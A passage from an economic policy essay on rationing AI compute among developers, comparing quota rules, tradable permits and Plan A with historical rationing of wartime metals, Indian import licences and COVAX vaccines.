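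Colossus 1's chips were worth more to Anthropic than to their owner. The supercomputer contains several types of GPU, which made it awkward for training xAI's Grok models but suitable for external inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Musk had said that his company didn't need all its capacity. Inc. Russia reports that SpaceX's share prospectus describes the deal with Anthropic as a way to earn money from unused compute.

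Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 if the deal runs to term, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*. But either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can recall its chips much as C could in the example. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), a second agreement has since raised the expected cost to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and notice on the first agreement is possible from January 2027, before much of Anthropic's replacement capacity arrives.

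This was a private deal, with no one rationing compute. It suggests even bitter rivals will lend capacity when the price is high enough, although Meta's decision not to supply Anthropic shows they won't always. A quota system that banned payments between developers would probably have left many of those 220,000 GPUs underused.

Pooling can also help small developers who need compute only some of the time. After one of its start-ups failed to find 120 GPUs for two months, the investor Y Combinator set up a cluster for its companies, according to Hindustan Times. Six start-ups that each needed 120 GPUs at different times of the year could share one set of 120, whereas separate year-round quotas would take 720.

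### Use it or lose it

A rationer can also take unused compute away, as the supercomputing centre at Argonne does. If a rationer checked C after six months and reassigned its 13.3 thousand unused chips to A and B for the rest of the year, it would recover half the loss. Checking after three months would recover three-quarters, but would be more likely to take chips from a developer still preparing for a large training run.

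Many congested airports use a stricter version, in which an airline keeps its take-off and landing slots for the next season only if it uses them at least 80 percent of the time. When the pandemic cut demand for flights in early 2020, some airlines flew nearly empty aircraft in Europe to keep their slots, until the European Union suspended the requirement.

An 80 percent rule for compute would have a similar effect. C would have to keep 26.7 thousand of its 33.3 thousand chips busy but would have useful work for only 20 thousand, so it would have to run pointless work on the other 6.7 thousand. It could repeat old experiments, train models that nobody wanted or generate text and delete it. If each chip and its cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts and electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, this would cost about $8 million a year. Renting the 13.3 thousand surplus chips at October's average H100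 price would cost about $320 million a year. If C expected to need them soon, running pointless work would be a cheap way to keep them.

There is some evidence that teams already inflate their compute use when it is monitored. According to ypyl's summary, some xAI teams reportedly reran completed tests to make their utilisation look higher.

A rationer would struggle to detect useless jobs from usage data alone, since they can keep a chip as busy as useful ones. It could look for repeated jobs or ask what each job produced, but it would then be judging merit, which formulas are supposed to avoid. A simpler remedy is to count lent chips as used. C could then protect its quota by lending 6.7 thousand chips to A or B, without using electricity on useless jobs.

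### When the aim is to slow AI down

Under a cap meant to slow AI, idle chips may be a benefit. If equal shares leave 13,300 of 100,000 chips unused, less compute goes into making models more capable. Letting developers lend those chips would raise the number in use by 15 percent, much as a looser cap would.

But accidental idleness is a poor way to slow AI, because it depends on which developers happen to get more chips than they can use. The rationer could get the same result openly by lowering the cap to 86.7 thousand chips and using the uniform rule. A and B would get 33.3 thousand each and C would get 20 thousand, the same amounts they use under rigid equal shares. The lower cap would also keep limiting total use if C grew, whereas under equal shares C's growth would put the idle chips to use.

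How long unused compute slows AI also depends on whether developers can save it. They can't store computing time, but a rule could let them carry over the permission to use it. If C saved 13.3 thousand chip-years annually for three years, it could use 73.3 thousand chips in the fourth, if it could find that many. C would then use no less compute over the four years than if it had used its full quota every year. More of the work would come later, which would allow more time for safety research but could also produce a sudden jump in capability when AI was more dangerous.

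Permission that expires at the end of each year prevents such a jump. The rationer should also leave the next year's quota unchanged when some of this year's goes unused, so that developers aren't encouraged to waste compute. Expiry doesn't guarantee that spare compute stays unused, because a developer might still run extra capability experiments in December, when it would lose little by doing so.

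Idle chips are harder to deal with than unused permissions, because a developer can switch the chips back on if the cap collapses or its government abandons the treaty. A country with a million chips in storage could speed up much faster than one that had never bought them. Inspectors would therefore need to count stored chips as well as running ones.

A rationer could also lend idle chips only to safety researchers. The National Research Platform already fills gaps in its schedule with interruptible jobs from an outside research network, which received 6.5 million hours on conventional processors in 2024. Safety experiments that can stop and restart could also fill such gaps. C might be more willing to lend to researchers than to A. The rationer would have to check that borrowers were doing safety research, perhaps by requiring them to publish it.

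## How wartime metals, import licences and vaccines were rationed

Most of the rules described so far exist only as proposals or in small compute programmes. Governments have applied similar rules to other scarce goods on a much larger scale. The United States rationed metals during the Second World War, India rationed imported materials in the 1950s and 1960s, and the international scheme COVAX rationed vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. In each case officials eventually changed the first rule because it worked badly.

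### Priority ratings for American metals

From the summer of 1940, American military orders could carry a priority rating, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. The ratings used the letters A, B and C, each with ten levels, with A-1 the highest. This was a crude need-based rule, because an official judged how urgent each order was but nobody had to check that there was enough metal for all the urgent orders.

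Officials soon gave out too many top ratings. As Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) explain in *The Paradox of Planning*, an official who rated a contract A-1 could avoid blame if it ran late. Contractors could rate the orders they placed with their own suppliers, and they also tended to choose A-1. In November 1941, the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added AA and AAA. The last set of grades was more stable, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute to a better supply of raw materials. But *General Priorities Program*, a history of how the atomic bomb project obtained its supplies, describes a gradual inflation of priorities throughout the war.

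America's entry into the war made the problem much worse. In the first half of 1942, the army, navy and other buyers placed more than $100 billion of contracts, which was more than the economy had produced in any previous year. The War Production Board, created that January, set quarterly limits on metal for each programme. But the officials who issued ratings exceeded those limits, and ratings had no expiry date. According to *Defensive War*, part of the official US history, a rating became only a "hunting license", which let its holder look for supplies but did not guarantee them.

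If a mill can make 100 tons of steel but has A-1 orders for 150, it can't use the ratings to decide which 50 tons to leave out, so buyers have to compete in other ways, such as ordering early or pestering the mill. In the summer of 1942, scores of production lines closed for lack of materials or parts. Inspectors also found shipyards holding steel they could not use for 18 months, although the navy urgently needed escort ships.

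### Asking every factory what it needed

The board's next scheme, the Production Requirements Plan, relied on much more evidence. Each manufacturer reported what it was making, the priority ratings on its orders, how much metal it had in stock and how much it would need in the coming months. Staff in Washington added up the requests and compared them with the supply. They divided the metal among broad programmes, cut each factory's request to fit, and authorised the factory to buy a fixed amount over three months.

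This had advantages over ratings. If the board had to cut a factory's copper, it could also cut the steel that the factory could no longer use. It could take existing stocks into account, and the reports revealed large excess inventories. The board also planned to hold some metal back for emergencies and mistakes.

But the workload was enormous. In 1942 the board made the plan compulsory for some 30,000 plants, according to *Defensive War*, or about 10,000 larger contractors, according to *Full Tide of War*, another part of the same history. Critics objected that many manufacturers didn't know how much metal went into which product, and that makers of parts seldom knew where the parts would end up. If officials lost a factory's paperwork, the factory might have to close even if it made a vital bombsight part. Because the plan was based on existing orders, it was also hard to adjust when the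 military needed something new. In late 1942, *Time* wrote that red tape had finally killed the plan.

The plan did not get an entirely fair trial. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite an earlier study that blamed its failure on too few staff, too little time to organise and opposition within the board. The army also opposed the plan, perhaps partly because it would have replaced the army's own rating system. The failure is therefore good evidence that one office could not quickly assess tens of thousands of factories, but weak evidence against assessing need among a few claimants, such as frontier AI developers.

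### Fixed allotments under the Controlled Materials Plan

In September 1942, the board put Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, in charge of materials. He had several competing proposals to work with. A committee returning from Britain recommended the British system of steel allocation, while a group of car engineers wanted to give contractors warrants for the metal they needed. The armed services wanted a fixed percentage of each metal to distribute themselves. Eberstadt brought the groups together behind locked doors, and on 2 November the board announced a compromise, the Controlled Materials Plan. It covered steel, copper and aluminium, and worked in four steps:

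1. Contractors listed the metal needed to make one unit of each product, including the metal their suppliers would use, and sent the lists to the government agency buying the product.
2. Each agency used the lists to estimate how much of each metal its programmes would need, and reported this to the board.
3. A committee of the board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed allotment for the quarter.
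4. The agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed shares on to their suppliers. Each share carried a number that worked like a ration ticket at the mill.

The plan started with seven agencies, including the War Department, the navy and the body responsible for civilian supplies. By the summer of 1943 there were fourteen, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). Manufacturers that sold common goods to many kinds of customer got their allotments directly from the board. Anyone who cheated could face a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

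The committee used its judgement, not a formula, to set a fixed budget for each agency, and each agency divided its budget according to its contractors' stated needs. The board's own *Controlled Materials Plan* required agencies to fit their programmes to their allotments, so an agency that received less than it had asked for had to choose what to cut.

There are good reasons to expect this to work better than ratings. A ticket gave its holder a set amount of metal in a set period, so the board could keep the total close to the supply. The fixed budgets also meant that exaggeration hurt the claimant's own organisation. If the army had 50 tons for tanks and trucks, an officer who overstated the tank programme's needs took steel from the army's own trucks, and his superiors had a reason to stop him. Under the ratings, he would have taken it from the navy or a railway.

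The agencies could still exaggerate when they applied to the board. Landon-Lane and Rockoff give these figures for the last quarter of 1943:

| Metal | Agencies' requests | Expected supply | Given to agencies | Passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

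The agencies asked for 27 percent more steel and 31 percent more copper than the board expected to have. Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute this both to overambitious programmes and to agencies that overstated their needs because they expected cuts. The office that allocated aluminium for aircraft apparently kept what one study calls a "double set of books" for the plan's first two quarters. It overstated how much metal it needed, and when the board gave it less than it requested, it did not cut aircraft production to match. But the board had to examine only a few large requests, which is much easier than examining thousands of small ones.

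Passing allotments down also gave power to intermediaries, since the military decided which of its contractors got metal and large contractors decided which suppliers did. Gropman, in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, considers the plan more accurate and equitable than its predecessor, but notes that it required many thousands of staff and a great deal of time.

### How much the plan achieved

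Landon-Lane and Rockoff used monthly figures to show that the Controlled Materials Plan deserves less credit for America's war production than most historians gave it for decades. Annual figures had made the plan look effective because munitions output rose, at constant prices, from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943, the year the plan came into force. But the plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when munitions output was already at 86 percent of its wartime peak. By another measure, war output grew only 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of that year.

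They also tested statistically for changes in the growth of munitions output. Growth sped up in most categories after the attack on Pearl Harbor and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Only ammunition sped up in between, in February 1943, before the plan had started. They conclude that factories took time to build and that high profits drew companies into war work.

By the time the plan took effect, metal was no longer very scarce. The table shows that agencies passed on less metal than they received. They may have been hoarding some of it, but other likely explanations are that they had asked for too much, needed less than before or found metal elsewhere. In a severe shortage, tickets would rarely have gone unused. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, and both then declined because orders fell.

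Some of the relief came from reducing total demand. The army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, which was close to what the army eventually received. *Full Tide of War* argues that no system of controls could have coped without such cuts.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff make a convincing case that the plan did not cause the surge in production. But this doesn't show that the plan was worse than ratings at dividing scarce metal, since the plan never faced a shortage as bad as that of 1942. Their regressions allow for a small positive effect. Shipbuilders' steel stocks also fell to a low relative to current use in August 1943, as one would expect if the plan reduced hoarding, but they soon rose again. Overall, there is much stronger evidence that ratings failed than that fixed allotments succeeded.

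The plan also left out parts such as valves, motors and bearings, which were sometimes scarcer than metal. Orders for these parts still followed priority ratings, and a manufacturer with too many top-rated orders had to fill them in the order they arrived. The navy could therefore get equipment for ships that would not launch for another year, while the army waited for something urgent. The board already scheduled production of some scarce parts, such as machine tools and compressors, and in February 1943 it began scheduling more. It later required some contractors to trace each part to the product that would use it, but dropped this in 1944 because the paperwork was unworkable. A plan that rationed chips but left out electricity could run into similar shortages.

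### India's import licences

After independence, India's government wanted to industrialise but had little foreign currency, so it limited imports and required companies to get a licence for them. A licence was valuable because imported goods sold in India for far more than they cost abroad. Economists call this extra value a rent, which is income someone receives because a good is restricted and not because they produced more.

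Indian officials had to divide import licences for materials such as metals and chemicals among thousands of factories. Jagdish Bhagwati and Padma Desai, in *India: Planning for Industrialization* (1970), found that officials lacked a clear economic basis for doing so and fell back on rough ideas of fairness, such as giving each factory a share proportional to its installed capacity. Capacity is fairly easy to check, and a factory with more machines can usually process more material. But the rule also let a company get more material by adding capacity.

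Suppose two factories can each process 100 tons of an imported material a year, and the government allows 100 tons of imports in total, divided in proportion to capacity. Each factory gets 50 tons and stands half idle. If the first doubles its plant, its share rises to 67 tons and its rival's falls to 33. If the rival then doubles its plant too, each gets 50 tons again, but three-quarters of their combined plant is now idle.

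Krueger (1974), in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, explained why a sensible owner might keep building even with machines already idle. Suppose a new plant costs 500,000 rupees and brings in licences that add 75,000 rupees a year to profits. Even if the plant never runs, the owner earns a 15 percent annual return, which may be better than the alternatives. Krueger expected the most idle capacity in industries where licences were most valuable. Within an industry, she expected it at the most efficient companies, because they gained the most from each extra ton.

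Other ways of dividing licences also caused waste. Krueger describes a system, common in developing countries, that shares out licences for consumer goods in proportion to applications. More companies then start importing, and each is too small to operate efficiently. When officials decide case by case, companies may spend money on trips to the capital, hire officials' relatives or pay bribes. Replacing the capacity formula with official judgement would therefore have removed one kind of waste but created another.

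Krueger estimated that rents from government controls in India were 14.6 billion rupees in 1964, or 7.3 percent of national income. Import licences made up 10.3 billion of this, which Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger* puts at 5.1 percent of national income. A government committee on corruption had said licences were worth between 100 and 500 percent of their face value. To be cautious, Krueger assumed that the rents were only 75 percent of the value of imports. Using 100 percent would raise the total for all controls to about 9 percent of national income. Her total also includes rough estimates for bank credit, railways, public investment, and controlled goods such as steel and cement. It leaves out permits to build factories because she had no good way to value them.

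She had better data for Turkey. In a sample covering about 10 percent of imports in 1968, the goods cost 1,443 million lira, including duties and charges, but sold wholesale for 3,568 million. If wholesalers needed a 50 percent markup to cover their costs, they would have charged about 2,164 million, so the licences were worth the remaining 1,404 million. Extending this estimate to all imports implies rents of about 15 percent of Turkey's national product.

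These figures measure how much the licences were worth, not how much was wasted in pursuing them. If a company got a licence without effort, the rent would be a transfer from consumers to the company, but if companies spent as much on winning licences as the licences were worth, the country would lose the whole amount. Krueger argued that competition pushes spending towards this level, but conceded that it is difficult or impossible to measure how far it does. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, put the cost of all such controls at 30 to 45 percent of national product in 1980–81. They covered many more controls, including those on labour and capital, and assumed that the cost equalled the full value of the rents, so their figure is probably an upper estimate.

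India's government changed its import licensing system in stages. It first let exporters earn licences. Exports were more useful to reward than idle factory capacity, but some exporters overstated their sales to get more licences. In 1966, the government devalued the rupee, which made imports more expensive and so made licences less valuable. It also made materials easier to import for 59 priority industries. But it didn't abolish licences for most materials and machinery until the reforms that began in 1991. By then, many companies had spent decades adapting to the controls and had reason to defend them.

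### COVAX and the case for population shares

The World Health Organization and two international vaccine organisations set up COVAX in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines and share them among countries. Rich countries could pay for their own doses, while donors paid for those going to 92 poorer countries and territories. In the first phase, each country would receive doses in proportion to its population, starting with enough for about 3 percent of its people, mainly health workers. Deliveries would continue until every participating country had enough for 20 percent, unless it had asked for less. In the second phase, COVAX would also consider how serious the threat was in each country and how vulnerable its people and health system were.

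Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, in *An Ethical Framework for Global Vaccine Allocation* (2020), argued that population was the wrong basis. They thought it a mistake to treat countries identically when they faced very different levels of death and hardship. Their alternative, the Fair Priority Model, has three phases:

- First, doses go where each would prevent the most years of life lost to early death. A death at 30 therefore counts for more than a death at 80.
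- Next, the allocation also takes account of how much poverty and economic loss the doses would prevent.
- Finally, countries with the highest rates of transmission get priority, to end the spread of the virus.

Suppose 1,000 doses would save 20 years of life in one country and 5 in another with the same population. Splitting a million doses equally would save 12,500 years of life, while sending them all to the first country would save 20,000. The gap would narrow if the first country vaccinated its most vulnerable people early, since later doses would then save fewer years.

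The argument for population shares is that nobody could predict those numbers reliably. At the end of May 2021, Peru had recorded about 180,000 COVID-19 deaths among 33 million people, and Vietnam about 50 among 98 million. Population shares entitled Vietnam to nearly three times as many doses as Peru, which looked absurd at the time. But Vietnam then had a severe wave and had recorded about 32,000 deaths by the end of the year. An allocation based on deaths up to May would have left Vietnam badly exposed.

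Every country also had health workers who needed protection, and governments were more likely to join a scheme if they knew in advance what they would get. A country that had controlled the virus through burdensome restrictions would have had reason to resent getting fewer doses because it had succeeded. These are good arguments for a small first share, but they weaken as the share approaches 20 percent, because some countries have much older populations than others. Nearly 30 percent of Japan's people were over 65, compared with about 2 percent of Uganda's, so covering 20 percent of each population would have left some elderly people in Japan unprotected while reaching many healthy young adults in Uganda.

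### Doses that arrived too late or too soon

The shortage of doses did more harm than the formula. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply directly from manufacturers, and when cases surged in India in March 2021, India restricted exports of the vaccine COVAX was relying on. But the formula also produced some strange results. In June 2021, COVAX sent about 530,000 doses to Britain, which had paid into the scheme but had already vaccinated most of its adults. That was more than twice what it sent to all of Africa that month.

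Some poorer countries could not use their doses before they expired. The Democratic Republic of the Congo received 1.7 million doses in March 2021, delayed its campaign because of safety concerns about the vaccine, and gave up about 1.3 million so that other African countries could use them. No one could tell from the country's population how many people its clinics could vaccinate in three months, or how many would agree to be vaccinated. Many donated doses arrived close to their expiry dates, which made them harder to use in time. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mainly for that reason.

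Under the Fair Priority Model, a dose that was likely to expire would in principle have counted for nothing, because an unused dose saves no lives. But someone would have had to forecast how quickly each country could vaccinate people, and a government that admitted its clinics were weak might have lost doses to a better-organised one. Helping that government run a vaccination campaign would have been better than letting its doses expire or sending them elsewhere.

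In the autumn of 2021, COVAX changed its approach and reserved its October supply for countries with low vaccination rates and few other sources of vaccine. In 2022, when it no longer had to ration, it relied more on what countries said they wanted and could use. In its January round it had 436 million doses to offer, but low-income countries asked for only 100 million for delivery by the end of May.

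### What carries over to compute

The most direct warning from these cases is that grandfathering quotas by existing chips, like India's capacity rule, rewards developers for buying more than they need. Less capacity would probably sit idle than in India, because developers could rent out chips they didn't need, while Indian law generally stopped companies from selling their licences or imported materials. But being able to rent out extra chips would also make buying them to win quota more attractive.

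Ratings for AI projects could also inflate. If a government gave priority to "safety-critical" training runs without limiting their total compute, officials and developers would have reasons to apply the label generously. Capping that total would force someone to choose among projects. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, and they could refuse orders that came without a ticket, as American steel mills did. COVAX had no such control over vaccine makers, which could sell to rich countries first.

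Chips last for years, while a factory uses up its steel and a clinic can give each dose only once. The War Production Board could correct a bad allotment in the next quarter. If an agency gave one developer 10,000 too many chips every year, and each chip lasted five years, the developer would eventually have 50,000 too many. The agency could avoid this by allocating computing time instead of chips, since it could assign the next hour to another developer.

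Spare compute is also much easier to redistribute than spare vaccines. When the Democratic Republic of the Congo gave up its doses, someone had to fly them to other countries in cold storage, but a developer can rent a data centre abroad and use it remotely. Remote access makes national quotas on compute much easier to evade.

The shortages may also differ in length. The shortages of wartime metals and COVID-19 vaccines had largely ended within a few years, and in both cases the later rule came when supply was already improving. India's shortage lasted much longer because government policy helped to maintain it. A legal or treaty cap on compute would be more like India's case, since it would create a shortage on purpose and give developers years to learn how to exploit the rules.

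The largest difference is that compute can do harm. A vaccine dose sent to the wrong country usually still protects someone, and the American agencies competing for steel were all trying to win the same war. Giving more to whoever could make good use of it was therefore a sensible aim, even when officials were bad at measuring who that was. AI developers don't share a single goal, and a rationer that correctly identified the most productive developer could still make the world less safe, because that developer may use its chips to build something dangerous.

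## Tradable quotas and mixed rules

India's government generally stopped companies from selling import licences, so a factory with too much material could not legally pass it to one with too little. A body rationing compute could avoid that waste by letting developers buy and sell quotas. The initial allocation would then have much less effect on who used the compute, though it would still determine who made money from the shortage.

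### How trading separates first owners from final users

Suppose each quota lets a developer run one H100-equivalent for a year. After paying for chips and electricity, A expects to earn $10,000 from each chip it can use, B $8,000 and C $12,000. With equal shares, each gets 33.3 thousand quotas, and C has 13.3 thousand more than it can use. If C sells these to A for $8,000 each, C receives $107 million and A gains $27 million after paying C.

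A can use another 13.3 thousand, and B will sell at anything above $8,000 because that is all it can earn from a chip. After both trades, A has 60 thousand quotas, while B and C have 20 thousand each. Developers end up with the same quotas from other starting points, as long as the price settles at about $8,000:

| First allocation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Pays $213 million | Receives $107 million | Receives $107 million |
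| Share of existing chips | Receives $80 million | No trade | Pays $80 million |
| Auction by the government | Pays $480 million | Pays $160 million | Pays $160 million |

The choice of formula is still worth $293 million a year to A, which would receive $80 million under one formula and pay $213 million under the other. Developers would therefore lobby over the starting formula as hard as ever. An auction gives the government $800 million that free quotas would leave with the developers.

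### Where trading breaks down

With only three developers, one can set the price if another won't sell. If the government grandfathers quotas by existing chips, A has 10,000 quotas to spare and C needs that many. A normally can't charge C much more than $8,000 each, because C could buy from B instead. But if B had committed all its quotas to a training run and wouldn't sell, A could charge almost $12,000. C would still get the chips, but it would pay nearly $40 million more.

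In that position, A might also refuse to sell. If C would use 10 thousand more chips to build a product that took $150 million of profit from A, A would not sell at any price C could afford. In an auction, A could buy all 100 thousand quotas for about $1.2 billion and leave 40 thousand unused to keep its rivals out. A rationer could limit how many quotas one developer may hold and make unused ones expire, but a holding limit would also stop a developer that needs more quotas from buying them.

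Developers may also need quotas in large blocks. A training run that needs 30,000 chips at once gets little use from 15,000, so a developer bidding for chips one at a time risks paying for only half of what it needs. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) describes combinatorial auctions, in which buyers bid for whole packages. One buyer could insist on an uninterrupted stretch of computing time, while another could offer to pause if someone else needed the data centre urgently. These auctions address the need for large blocks but don't increase the number of bidders.

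Trading can also fail if selling a quota now reduces the seller's future quota. Suppose C must use 80 percent of its 33.3 thousand quotas to get the same number next year. It can safely sell only half of its 13.3 thousand spare quotas. Selling the other half would bring in $53 million, but C would lose next year's quotas, worth $267 million at the same price.

The European Union's carbon market had a similar rule. Factories received free permits based on their past output, but a factory whose output fell below half that level lost half its permits the following year. A cement plant with 700,000 permits worth €7 each would lose almost €2.5 million if its output fell from 50 to 49 percent of the past level.

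*EU ETS, Free Allocations, and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) compares the 2012 output of 246 plants that make clinker, the main ingredient of cement, with an estimate of what they would have made without the thresholds. The thresholds led to 5.8 million extra tonnes of clinker, about 5 percent of EU output, and 5.2 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide. The response was strongest where demand for cement was weak, especially in Spain and Greece.

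The thresholds reduced surplus free permits by 6.4 million, but Branger and colleagues calculated that tying permits directly to current output would have removed another 40 million. This is a good argument against sharp thresholds for compute. A smooth link to current use is also flawed, because every extra hour of computing earns more permits.

### The highest bidder may not be the safest user

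The harm from compute depends on who uses it, so a regulator that lets developers trade compute quotas has to consider who buys them as well as set the total. A pollution regulator can set the total and ignore who buys the permits, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it.

Suppose each chip causes $5,000 of expected harm to other people when A runs it and $1,000 when B does. Net of that harm, A's chips are worth $5,000 each to society and B's are worth $7,000. A still outbids B, because it earns $10,000 per chip to B's $8,000 and doesn't pay for the harm. Charging each developer for the harm it causes would let B outbid A, but nobody can yet measure the harm from frontier AI well enough to set such a charge.

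A cap still limits how much compute the most reckless bidder can get. Any further safety has to come from rules about who may bid, what they may do with the compute, or how many permits they need.

### Allowances for running AI models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable allowances to make AI more energy-efficient and help smaller companies. Their scheme covers only inference, because they think a cap on training would be harsh and unrealistic. A public body would give each large company free allowances according to this formula:

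allowances = computing output × benchmark × assistance factor

Computing output is the number of arithmetic operations the company performs. The benchmark is the power a reasonably efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the public body can raise it to reward clean energy or lower it to punish past violations. Allowances are free because Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to move abroad if they have to buy them.

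Suppose A and C each performed 1,000 units of computing for customers last year and the benchmark is 0.8 units of power per unit of computing. Each gets 800 allowances. A needs 1 unit of power per unit of computing, so it is 200 allowances short of repeating last year's work. C needs only 0.75, so it can repeat its work and sell 50 allowances to A. A then has to cut its computing by 15 percent or become more efficient.

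Bornstein and Bedi also give a short proof that trading reduces computing. In their model, a company wants better performance but pays a cost a for each unit of computing. If k measures how quickly performance improves with computing, the best amount of computing without the scheme is

x = (k / a)^(1 / (k + 1))

With the scheme, each unit the company uses is one it can't sell at the allowance price b, so the best amount falls to

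x = (k / (a + b))^(1 / (k + 1))

If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, computing falls from 10 units to about 7.1. The company is also better off if its free allowances cover more than about 8.3 units.

The proof assumes a fixed number of free allowances, but under the formula they grow with computing. In the example, each extra unit that A runs uses 1 allowance now and earns 0.8 later, so A pays only about a fifth of the price. Each extra unit that C runs uses 0.75 and earns 0.8, so the scheme encourages C to compute more. If both companies doubled their computing, the formula would double their allowances. Averaging output over two years, as the EU does, would delay this effect but not remove it. The scheme therefore lacks a firm cap unless the public body keeps lowering the benchmark.

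The formula also measures output by the computing a company uses, so it rewards using more. If C found a way to answer the same questions with half the computing, it would at first have plenty of allowances to sell. Once the formula took account of the change, C would get 400 allowances and need 375, leaving 25 to sell, half as many as before the improvement. Bornstein and Bedi praise the Chinese developer DeepSeek for this kind of saving, yet their formula would eventually penalise it. Counting answered questions instead would avoid the problem, but companies could then produce huge numbers of easy answers.

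Small companies might not benefit either, because the newest chips use the least power per operation and large companies tend to get them first. The greatest safety weakness is that training is exempt. A company short of allowances could move chips from serving customers to training a more capable model, the opposite of what the AI Futures Project's 70 percent minimum for external inference is meant to achieve.

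### Permits weighted by risk

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes capping the total compute used for high-stakes training runs and requiring permits for them. A regulator would decide which runs are high-stakes, set the cap and sell the permits. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier for each developer, so that a developer with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme.

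Suppose all the compute in the example is for high-stakes training and A has a multiplier of 1.5, B 0.8 and C 1. Since A needs 1.5 permits to run a chip that earns $10,000, it will pay at most $6,667 per permit. B will pay up to $10,000 and C up to $12,000. With 100 thousand permits for sale, the multipliers change the result considerably:

| Developer | Chips used with ordinary permits (thousand) | Permits bought with multipliers (thousand) | Chips used with multipliers (thousand) |
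|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 26.7 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 50.0 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20.0 |

This is the most direct way to address the problem of permits going to the highest bidder. It gives A a strong reason to improve, since with a multiplier of 1 it could run 40,000 chips on the same 40,000 permits. But a developer that expects large enough profits can still outbid safer rivals. With these multipliers, A would outbid B if A expected to earn more than $15,000 per chip.

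Christoph argues that compute is easier to regulate than a model's capabilities because cloud companies already meter it. That is true of the cap, but the multiplier depends on the safety evaluations that compute limits were supposed to make less important. A developer could gain more by persuading an evaluator to lower its multiplier than by making its systems safer. The total number of chips is also uncertain because it depends on the multipliers. If evaluators gave every developer a multiplier of 0.8, 100,000 permits would cover 125,000 chips.

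Christoph recognises that developers might split a training run into pieces below the threshold, and that governments could misuse the monitoring to spy on companies. He compares the scheme to bank regulation, where riskier assets require more capital, and considers imperfect prices better than none. But he suggests no values for the cap or the multipliers, so the size of the scheme's effect is hard to judge.

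He also points out that the EU initially issued too many carbon permits, so their price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 percent since 2005, although other policies and the growth of renewable power also contributed. A compute regulator might not have years to correct such a mistake, because a dangerous model can't be untrained.

### Auctioned permits in Plan A

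The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, goes much further. It recommends, rather than predicts, Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and bring other countries into the arrangement. In its scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes a plan under which countries would cap their production of AI chips and robots. They would auction tradable permits to build them and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Unlike Christoph's permits, which cover using chips for training, these cover building them, so a permit sold by mistake could add to the world's compute for years.

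Other parts of the plan limit what every buyer can do, so the auction doesn't have to find the safest developer. Chips would go to monitored data centres, and the two countries would gradually raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, reports that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 150,000 hidden out of every 10 million. The project estimates that a secret effort using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

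The dividend would start at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reach $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. For 340 million Americans, the total would rise from $8.5 trillion to $544 trillion a year, more than four times what the whole world now produces. These figures depend on AI causing extraordinary economic growth. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* considers the economic projections too optimistic but argues that the plan could survive much slower growth.

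Growiec and colleagues find that permits would spread the income from compute but leave its ownership concentrated. They see one advantage over a tax on existing chips. Companies would need permits before they could build, so they would find it harder to avoid paying. But selling to the highest bidder is hard to reconcile with the plan's aim of helping dozens of companies reach the frontier. Making all AI research public would help the smaller companies catch up, but they would still need permits.

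The most serious objection to the agreement itself is that it has no procedure for settling disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points to a scene in which the American and Chinese presidents bargain and threaten each other over whether to ban a new training method. They would presumably have to settle the number of permits the same way. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and that even a loose agreement would be better than none.

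The same critique objects to Plan A's surveillance. The plan would cap private inference, where nobody stores users' questions or the answers, at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while allowing up to 100 billion for inference without this protection. The author who replied said the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

The monitoring technology isn't ready either. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the plan needs declarations covering about 99 percent of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, although by the project's own assessment many of the necessary systems don't exist. Demand could also move to chips outside the cap. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan would extend cap-and-trade to consumer chips, or require designs that can't train AI, if production of those chips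 approached about twice its current level.

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. This is a fair criticism of the plan as a forecast. A single country could try a permit auction without the rest of Plan A, but it would need its own limits on what the winners could do.

### A mixed rule for A, B and C

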